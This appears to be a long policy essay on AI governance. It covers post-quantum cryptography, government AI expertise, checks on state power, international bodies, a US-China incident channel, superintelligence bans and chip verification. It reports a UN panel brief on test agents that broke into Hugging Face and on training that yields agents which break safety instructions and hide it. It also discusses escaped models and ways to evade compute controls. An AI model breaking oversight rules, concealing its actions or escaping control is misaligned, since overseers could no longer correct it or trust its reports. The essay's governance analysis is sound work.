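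The remaining problem was organisations' slow adoption of post-quantum cryptography, and US policy had been inconsistent. A 2022 memorandum aimed for a government-wide switch by 2035. In January 2025, President Biden told agencies to move "as soon as practicable", but President Trump removed that instruction five months later (Livesay, 2025, *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO*). In June 2026, Trump reversed course with an order called Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks, which requires agencies to protect their most important systems by the end of 2030, or the end of 2031 for digital signatures (The Hacker News, 2026).

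The order gave each agency head 30 days to name somebody to lead the switch, according to Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program*. But the federal deadlines look late, since Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, at least three and a half years earlier. Spies can also copy encrypted files now and read them once they can break the encryption, so more secrets are exposed with each year of delay.

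Classified and military networks have a separate timetable. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told their operators to "immediately accelerate" the switch to quantum-resistant methods. New purchases for these networks must use them from 1 January 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) summarises the agency's advice, which includes listing every place where a system uses the older algorithms and deciding what to do about equipment that cannot be updated.

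Private companies have had encouragement but no comparable deadline. Eight large technology companies endorsed a faster switch, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). They can afford the work more easily than a small water company can. An executive at the security firm Keyfactor told Otto that infrastructure operators may lack the money and staff to move quickly. Keyfactor sells help with this problem, but the claim is plausible.

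The new standards may eventually need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical case for two of them, although it found no practical way to break either. A hospital that completes an expensive replacement of its cryptography might have to do it again. The NSA wants systems whose algorithms are easy to replace, which is a better aim than relying on any particular algorithm.

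The public warnings were less successful. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA was urging immediate action that same day. The agencies did not name the affected algorithms. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts trying to reassure businesses the next day while still advising them to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Britain's cybersecurity chief recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

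Some vagueness was justified, because naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But officials could have prepared separate instructions for banks, small businesses and the public without revealing anything about the flaws. An emergency plan should include drafts of these instructions.

### Expertise inside government

The NSA has employed cryptographers for decades, so it had people who could judge what the companies reported. Governments have much less experience with AI systems that might escape control or automate research. Marsh wrote in 2025 that only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government understood what was happening in AI development.

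One of his remedies is a Joint Select Committee on AGI, with members from both houses of Congress. It would last two years, investigate the AI companies and study how the country should prepare for very rapid progress. It could hold hearings, issue subpoenas, examine confidential material and hire specialist staff. Existing committees are large and overworked, and AI affects nearly all the subjects they cover. A small committee could also work out which measures need to start early and which can wait.

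This is one of the more practical proposals in the field, because Congress knows how to create a committee and needs no new technology to do it. Marsh doesn't specify the committee's size, its budget or how party leaders would choose its members. That choice matters because ambitious legislators with little interest in the subject could spend two years holding hearings for show. The committee would only investigate, so Congress would still have to pass any resulting bill, something Marsh admits it has struggled to do.

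The executive branch can recruit more quickly. Marsh notes that it can appoint experts directly, create a reserve corps under the Defense Production Act, set up a civilian advisory board, and borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He would send most of these recruits to the White House and the Commerce Department, in small teams with broad responsibilities. A brilliant researcher whose manager knows nothing about AI would achieve little and probably leave.

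Pay is an obstacle because AI companies offer far more than any government. Borrowed staff can help, since their home institution may cover most of their salary, but that institution may also have views about policy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't cover people from for-profit companies, who have much of the relevant knowledge. Political loyalty tests would shrink the pool of candidates further. Marsh also worries about applicants who mainly want influence, and conflict-of-interest rules catch only some of them.

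Testing institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already give governments some of this expertise, but if a test reveals a serious danger, another agency needs the authority and staff to run a national response.

In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. An intelligence chief can bring together secret information from many agencies, which should help with foreign threats. But the director does not regulate companies, so another agency would have to act on much of what the task force learned. Unlike a committee of Congress, the task force also depends on the president's support, and a later president could disband it.

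### Checks on a more capable state

A government that understands AI well can respond better to an emergency, but it can also use AI more effectively against its own citizens. Marsh accepts that adding AI expertise to government could help an administration take control of the AI industry or concentrate power in other ways. He considers this a minor drawback, because the United States is fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret.

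As a government automates more, its past resistance to coups becomes a less reliable guide to its future resistance. A coup is difficult partly because many soldiers and officials have to go along with it. Amodei fears that a fully automated drone army would obey illegal orders that trained people might refuse, and Chan and colleagues expect that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

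Keeping the government ignorant would not solve this. An administration can buy powerful AI without understanding it, and legislators who know little about the technology would struggle to restrain that administration. Companies can abuse power too, as Amodei notes, citing the East India Company. It also matters where experts work, because those who work for Congress or the courts add to the checks on a president, while those in the White House mostly add to the president's own capacity.

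Officials may need to shut down a data centre within minutes if a dangerous model is running there. But Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. A statute could reduce that risk by making each shutdown order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it.

Amodei's June essay contains four proposals to limit how the state uses AI. The most dramatic is to make autonomous weapons respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This could mean giving judges or a legal review panel control of an "off switch", having developers train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, or both.

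Suppose a president sent armed drones against protesters and a court ordered the drones to stop. The court's off switch would work only if the president's officers couldn't override it, yet anyone who stole the court's codes could disable the country's defences during a war. Training the weapons to recognise legitimate authority avoids a single switch, but software would then have to settle a constitutional dispute when people disagree most about who is in charge. Amodei doesn't specify which court would act, how quickly or by what standard. His second proposal, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by the police, avoids many of these difficulties because a judge would have no such order to review. The ban would still need a definition of "fully autonomous".

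Closing the data-broker loophole is easier to turn into law. American police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar records from brokers without one. AI makes these purchases more valuable because it can search the records of millions of people and infer things that no human analyst would have had time to look for. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill against the practice, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not. The drafting is largely done, so the main obstacle is a lack of votes.

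Amodei would also give people a right to AI advice when the government takes action against them. If a tax agency used a powerful model to build a case against a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper would get access to one at least as capable. He suggests basing the right on administrative law, due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer, which covers only criminal prosecutions. The principle is attractive but difficult to apply. Two models can be equally capable overall but differ greatly at tax law, and the agency would still have more data and more money to run its model. Amodei doesn't explain who would pay for the shopkeeper's access or what would happen if the government's model were secret.

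Chan and colleagues propose a broader version in which citizens and civil society groups get timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses. They also suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and publishing the specifications that govern their behaviour. Publication would be fairly simple for a model that handles benefit claims but much harder for one that selects military targets.

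None of these measures would require the government to get the legislature's consent before introducing AI on a large scale. Oakland and Seattle already require their city councils to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it. A national version of this rule could cover any system that directs weapons, monitors a large part of the population or replaces a substantial share of the officials in an agency. Legislators would have to define "substantial", and they would need a way to approve classified systems without publishing the details.

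The form of consent would also matter. Congress can already try to block major arms sales after the president notifies it of them, but the president can veto the attempt, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. A rule that kept an AI system switched off until Congress voted to turn it on would be much harder for a president to ignore.

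## International bodies and coalitions

A national emergency plan does not let officials switch off a server in another country. If a dangerous model copied itself abroad, they would need a foreign counterpart to call, and the two sides would have to agree quickly on what had happened. Several international bodies already help governments compare evidence, test models and talk to one another. Unlike an arms-control treaty, they do not limit what anyone may build, and none appears to publish its own budget.

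| Body | Job | Members | Main output | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess the evidence on AI outside military uses | 40 experts from all regions | Preliminary report in July 2026; a first brief in September | Active |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Let governments discuss AI policy | Open to every UN member | First meeting in Geneva, July 2026 | Next meeting in New York in 2027 |
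| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Second edition is current |
| Network of national AI institutes | Compare and improve ways of testing models | Nine countries and the EU | Joint testing exercises | Britain coordinates it |
| AI summits | Reach political agreement | Depends on the host | Declarations; company promises in 2024 | Switzerland hosts the next one in 2027 |

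### Shared scientific assessment

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations.

The UN panel has a wider remit and a stronger claim to speak for the world. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report covers seven areas, including economics, security and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

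Yearly reports on AI quickly go out of date. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that continues, AI will be able to do tasks three to eight times as complex by the time the next report appears.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has therefore started to publish shorter briefs. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examines how OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, and it came out within months of the break-in. Its immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control,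 but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The main difficulty for the UN's AI panel is that governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political pressure to be credible. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's founding resolution handles the conflict by calling for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That wording is deliberately open, so that governments can accept it whether they want strict rules or none. The resolution is quite specific about who writes the reports and how often, but it doesn't require governments to act on them, and the panel can't make a company hand over records.

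### Common tests

A network of national institutes exists partly to keep countries that test the same model from reaching opposite conclusions, since a company could then quote the more favorable one. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A year later, they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

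In their first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. A law that blocks a model's release because of a failed test would depend on such details.

No member has to accept another's test results. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe rely on much of each other's certification work under a formal agreement, but no similar agreement exists yet for AI. A proposal for mutual recognition would need to specify the tests, the institutes qualified to run them, and what a member could do if it distrusted a result.

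China isn't in the network. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries are supposed to share testing methods through a new dialogue. Both will probably withhold a lot, because a detailed test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack also shows an attacker what to ask for.

### Summits and the Global Dialogue

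At the Bletchley summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, the most concrete result of any of the summits so far. California and other US states have since made much of what the companies promised a legal requirement.

The later summits dealt less with safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but its commitments were voluntary. A host who wants many signatures has a strong reason to remove anything a government might have to carry out.

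The Global Dialogue avoids this bargaining because its co-chairs summarize the discussion and governments don't have to negotiate a final text. It also gives countries that would never be invited to a small summit a chance to speak. But a government can attend every meeting without agreeing to anything, and President Trump would currently go no further than that. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

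### Sharing access, and a CERN for AI

Most countries have no frontier company to regulate, and their governments are often more worried about being left out. Existing help is small. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit, started with $400 million for public-interest projects. In February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries. He specified an amount and a purpose, but governments would still have to decide who contributes and who chooses the recipients.

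A "CERN for AI" would give its members joint ownership of a frontier laboratory, which no international body has now. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states that pay according to their national income and share the results. An AI version could train its own frontier models or concentrate on safety research that companies have little reason to fund. People use the name for both, although the first would add another competitor at the frontier and the second might not.

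Money is one difficulty for a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN. CERN's members together contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European one and estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The largest technology companies spend far more than that on data centres. A laboratory that started behind them would have trouble catching up, so safety research looks like the better use of a limited budget.

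CERN's convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An international AI laboratory that followed the same rule on openness would publish models that anyone could misuse. If it kept them secret, its members would have to decide which governments' staff could see the weights and what would happen when a member left. Most proposals for a "CERN for AI" leave these questions to the founders, but the Brussels blueprint is much more specific.

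### A crisis line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it days earlier, saying that the two leading AI powers needed to become more transparent to each other (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier for Beijing to accept.

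The White House described the agreement as creating a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The difference is harmless for now, but it could matter if an ordinary model caused a disaster and one side argued that the channel was only for something more advanced.

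The agreement gives the United States and China a rough duty to warn each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one. Neither government appears to have answered these questions since.

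The most detailed public answers are in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The paper predates the September agreement. In its main option, the State Department would respond in Washington, with technical help from CAISI, which already tests the big companies' models. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, would respond together in Beijing. The option relies on civilian bodies because military channels are more likely to go silent during a political quarrel.

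The people answering would have authority only to pass on technical facts, not to promise that their government would shut anything down. An incident would qualify if an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangered life or property and required an urgent, large-scale response. Attacks that one side blamed on the other would go through different channels.

Suppose an American company's model escaped and began disrupting a Chinese power grid. The State Department could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered this, and CAISI could explain how to recognise and block the model's traffic. But the Chinese engineers wouldn't know whether to believe them, since an attacker would say the same thing. In the first hour it may be impossible to tell an accident from an attack, so a communication channel that sends hostile incidents elsewhere could fail just when it is most useful. Sharing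 data that the other side can check would help more than assurances.

Bessent has described the new channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Read literally, this would leave out incidents involving a third country's models. A 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline includes a hypothetical example, in which China discovers that a laboratory in a third country has trained a model that is acquiring assets on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

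Calls might also go unanswered. This happened on the existing hotline between Beijing and Washington after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too long to wait during a fast-moving cyberattack. The channel Elmgren and Koh propose would be voluntary, so there would be no penalty for not answering. They hope regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep it working.

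They have some historical support. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour, so they find faults quickly. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren studied talks such as the two militaries' meetings on safety at sea. They found that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But a test call shows only that the equipment works, and China has let working lines go unanswered for political reasons. The protocol should also specify what the caller does if no one replies within, say, 15 minutes. For example, the caller could contact a named second office and send the technical warning directly to network operators.

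Trump and Xi reached another understanding in Shenzhen in November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says it covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, then says that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first version would put a person in charge of every drone that shoots down a missile. President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much narrower but leaves less room for argument. The new, looser wording lets both armies keep developing autonomous weapons while their leaders announce an agreement. It may still be worth having, as long as people understand that neither side could show that the other had broken it.

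### A coalition of democracies, with or without China

Amodei proposes organising cooperation around a group of like-minded democracies. Members would freely share AI chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, share economic benefits such as faster approval of new medicines, and defend each other with and against AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. The group would admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

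No existing alliance combines all of this. The closest on chips is Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains from December 2025. Its signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, and it contains no commitment to become less repressive.

Amodei's argument depends on how much of an advantage a lead in AI gives. He expects that a country three years behind could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines, and that AI could make dictatorships permanent. If so, it is extremely important that democracies develop advanced AI first, and selling chips to a rival would be reckless. Withholding chips also lets the coalition offer access to them in return for accepting its conditions, which a government would have little reason to do if it could buy the chips anyway.

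The case for including China from the start is that many of the dangers, such as an escaped model or an engineered virus, would reach countries outside the coalition as well as its members. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, reasoned similarly in 2023 when he invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some in his own party. Beijing also seems to take the risks seriously. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has warned about losing control of technology. If democracies write the rules first and invite China later, Beijing may prefer its own institutions, such as the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in 2025.

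Excluding China could also make conflict more likely, because a coalition set up to stay ahead would give China more reason to strike or threaten first. Amodei could fairly reply that giving China equal access to chips might only make the race closer and tempt each side to cut corners on safety. People who distrust Beijing also worry that it would demand concessions for taking part in safety talks. Elmgren and Koh answer that this is less likely if both governments expect to benefit from the talks.

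The evidence on chip controls is mixed. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, which suggests that the controls still have an effect. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, as they tried to build up a domestic supply. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, far short of the three-year lead in Amodei's comparison.

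The two approaches are easier to combine than their supporters tend to suggest. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. It makes sense to include China in scientific assessment and incident warnings now, because both are worth little without the second-largest AI power, and to argue about chips separately. But China could cancel an AI channel over the next round of export controls, as it cancelled military talks in 2022 over a congressional visit to Taiwan.

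Amodei's coalition proposal is clear about what members would share and whom they would deny it to. He names two pending American bills, the MATCH and OVERWATCH acts, as a first step on export controls. He doesn't specify the founding members, a treaty, a secretariat, a budget, or who would judge whether a country had met the standards. That judgment could be awkward even for the founders, because members would need safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States, including closing the data-broker loophole, which the country hasn't done.

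## Bans and verified limits on building more capable AI

None of the international bodies and coalitions described so far limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Some campaigners, researchers and legislators want such limits, ranging from a pause on large training runs to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Such a law has to describe a system that does not exist yet, clearly enough for developers to know in advance which projects are illegal. If the limit is international, each government also needs a way to check that the others comply.

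### Where to draw the line

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Most people can understand that definition, which suits a public appeal. But a prosecutor could prove a violation only after somebody had built and tested the system, and by then the ban would have failed.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, tries to be more practical. He separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway process leading to superintelligence, from the powerful general systems they should manage. He wants definitions of prohibited work to be as precise as possible and easy to check, so he relies heavily on computing power, which inspectors can count. He suggests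 capping training at about 10^27 operations and a model's running speed at about 10^20 operations per second.

A company can calculate before a training run whether it would exceed a cap of 10^27 operations. But the cap, like California's compute threshold, would get weaker as algorithms improved, so someone would need the authority to keep lowering it.

ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants to ban the routes to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by its founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would outlaw superintelligence for about 20 years, along with AI that substantially improves other AI, systems that can escape human control, and agents with open-ended goals of their own. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. ControlAI drafted a bill on superintelligence that the Labour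 MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines a description of superintelligence, a compute threshold and a list of warning signs.

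According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would count an AI system as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to wipe people out or take power from them. The first of these definitions was broader three weeks earlier, when Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

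The list of warning signs would have much more immediate effects, because the bill would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless or intentional violations.

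Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The objection seems right, because the sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Read literally, the bill might even make it a crime for a student to keep a model on a university server, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

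Supporters could reply that the law has to cover precursors to superintelligence, because a ban that applied only to unmistakable superintelligence would come too late. That position is coherent, but it amounts to banning current frontier AI, which is a different proposal from the one in the bill's title and needs a different defence. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of simple systems, but whether the bill would pause general-purpose models depends on how narrowly officials and courts read the list.

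In 1994, Congress banned "assault weapons" partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers removed the features and sold very similar rifles. If a law banned AI models by their abilities, developers could not easily remove the banned ability and keep the useful one, because a model that writes excellent software can also write software for AI research.

The temporary pause is easier to apply. It would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill does well on the earlier test of specificity for actor, trigger, duty and penalty. The end of the pause is less definite because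 it depends partly on staffing, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), who quotes them in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Marcus (2026), who favors strict regulation, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

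In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, which he hopes some Republicans would support. The existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a drafter would have to decide how much of the work a human must still do and how an inspector would measure that.

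A limit on construction is far easier to define than a limit on capability. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors could easily tell whether someone was breaking it. But it would also block data centres that only run hospital software, while AI companies could keep training better models in the data centres they already have.

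### Plan A and its rivals

All these bills would bind companies in one country, although the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, starts with an international agreement. It recommends a "Plan A" and predicts its effects through a story in which governments adopt the plan and the rest of the world reacts.

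The plan grew out of a scheme that the AI Futures Project had been using internally. Marsh set it out in 2025:

| Plan | Who is in charge | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and other governments | Agree to slow down, and check on one another |
| B | The US government, without a strong international deal | Build a lead of at least a year, then spend it on making AI safe; sabotage projects that won't cooperate |
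| C | One or more fairly cautious companies | Gather computing power to get ahead, then spend the lead on safety |
| D | Companies in an open race | Race; a handful of employees work on the risks |

Marsh thinks, without having calculated it, that Plan A would roughly halve the risk of an AI or human takeover compared with Plan B, and that Plans C and D are worse. Marsh argues that Plan B has no good ending. The United States could use its lead to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it doesn't fully trust. China might anticipate either move and escalate towards war. The two countries could also strike a deal late in the race, but there would then be more chips to track and less trust, so it would be better to make the deal earlier. However, Marsh considers Plan A the least likely of the four.

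In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. AI companies then have to publish all their AI research. This lets each government see what the other's companies are doing. It also lets dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single firm or ruler controls the only superintelligence. The companies make their systems more capable slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Throughout, the countries deliberately maintain "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which each side can destroy the other's computing capacity.

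The plan's boldest proposal is to publish all research. Secret research makes rivals fear the worst, and openness would remove much of that fear. But it would also give every new method to terrorists, governments outside the deal and anyone running a hidden project, so the plan depends on preventing them from getting large numbers of chips.

It also assumes there will be enough time. AI Futures expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so a deal in 2029 might come too late. The group would prefer an earlier deal, but the story needed a definite date. The other big assumption is that both leaders will want a deal. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States would keep its lead over China.

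AI Futures wrote the plan as a story because, like Marsh, the group thinks this exposes a policy's weaknesses. But a story follows only one course of events, which its writers choose. A reader can check whether the events are consistent with each other, but not how likely they are.

### Counting chips and controlling their use

A deal could fail if one side suspects the other of hiding chips or of using declared chips for forbidden training. Marsh has a proposal for each problem.

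The first is a chip registry, a database of every AI chip above a certain speed, with its location and owner. Inside the United States, the government could probably demand the information under the Defense Production Act. Abroad, intelligence agencies could start by looking for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat. China could keep its own registry, and the two countries could compare them.

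Production records would help inspectors find undeclared chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could add up what those factories shipped, then subtract the chips in the registry and those that owners had verifiably scrapped. Any difference would be chips that were hidden, smuggled or miscounted. This works best for chips not yet made, because records of past sales are incomplete and smugglers have falsified some of them. China also makes a growing share of its own chips in factories that foreigners cannot inspect.

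For declared chips, Marsh wants the government to develop equipment that makes a data centre "inference-only". Such a data centre could run finished models from an approved list (inference) but could not create or change models (training). The owner could keep selling AI services, so AI companies would have less reason to fight the deal than if inspectors unplugged their machines. Marsh suggests paying for prototypes with public money, trying them in small data centres, and then requiring new data centres to be ready for quick conversion. An agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors would do the work.

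Nobody has yet shown that such a conversion would withstand a determined government. One approach limits the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can run a finished model. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to others on a fixed list, which would cap the size of a group. Chips could also require a new licence after a set number of operations, or work only in a known location. Phones already use similar hardware to block unapproved operating systems.

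These methods leave a gap. In a growing part of training, a model attempts problems many times, which is inference, and then learns from the best attempts. An inference-only data centre could lawfully generate the attempts and send them to a small hidden site for training. Approved models could also help a secret project with its research. Auditors would therefore need some idea of what the models were doing, and companies and their customers would probably resist that.

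### How many hidden chips would matter

A rough calculation shows how good a registry would have to be. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training project might achieve 40% of that. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one chip contributes about 10^21 operations in that time. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

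| Hidden chips | Electricity needed | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 83 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month |

A site with 100,000 chips would use as much power as more than 100,000 American homes, so spies would have a good chance of finding it. A site with 10,000 would use about as much as a large factory and could be hidden inside one. If the world had 20 million such chips and the registry covered 99% of them, 200,000 would be unregistered. Those chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in five months if they were all in one place. To leave only 10,000 unregistered, the registry would have to cover 99.95%.

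Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for two years, 10,000 chips could train in about 11 months a model that would have taken them eight years before. Under Plan A, a secret project could read about these algorithms instead of finding them through experiments, which would normally take a lot of extra computing power.

On the other hand, a hidden project is dangerous mainly if it gets ahead of what everyone else may lawfully build. Under a permanent cap, it only has to pass a fixed limit, and doing so gets easier every year. It would have to overtake the lawful companies under Plan A, since they keep improving their models and have far more chips. This is a strong argument for a managed slowdown over a permanent ban, if the lawful companies' models are safe.

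### Treaties, inspectors and threats

The most complete draft treaty takes the opposite approach to research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute, based in Berkeley, has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took, and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller clusters matter little at present.

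The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This deals directly with the problem of better algorithms, but it would be extremely hard to enforce, because an algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper and a researcher can work on one at home. Governments would have to watch scientists closely and censor some of their papers, which even many people who fear AI would find unacceptable.

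Both this treaty and Plan A's registry resemble nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures the nuclear material that countries declare and uses cameras and seals to detect diversion. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and points out that chips, unlike uranium, can have built-in controls.

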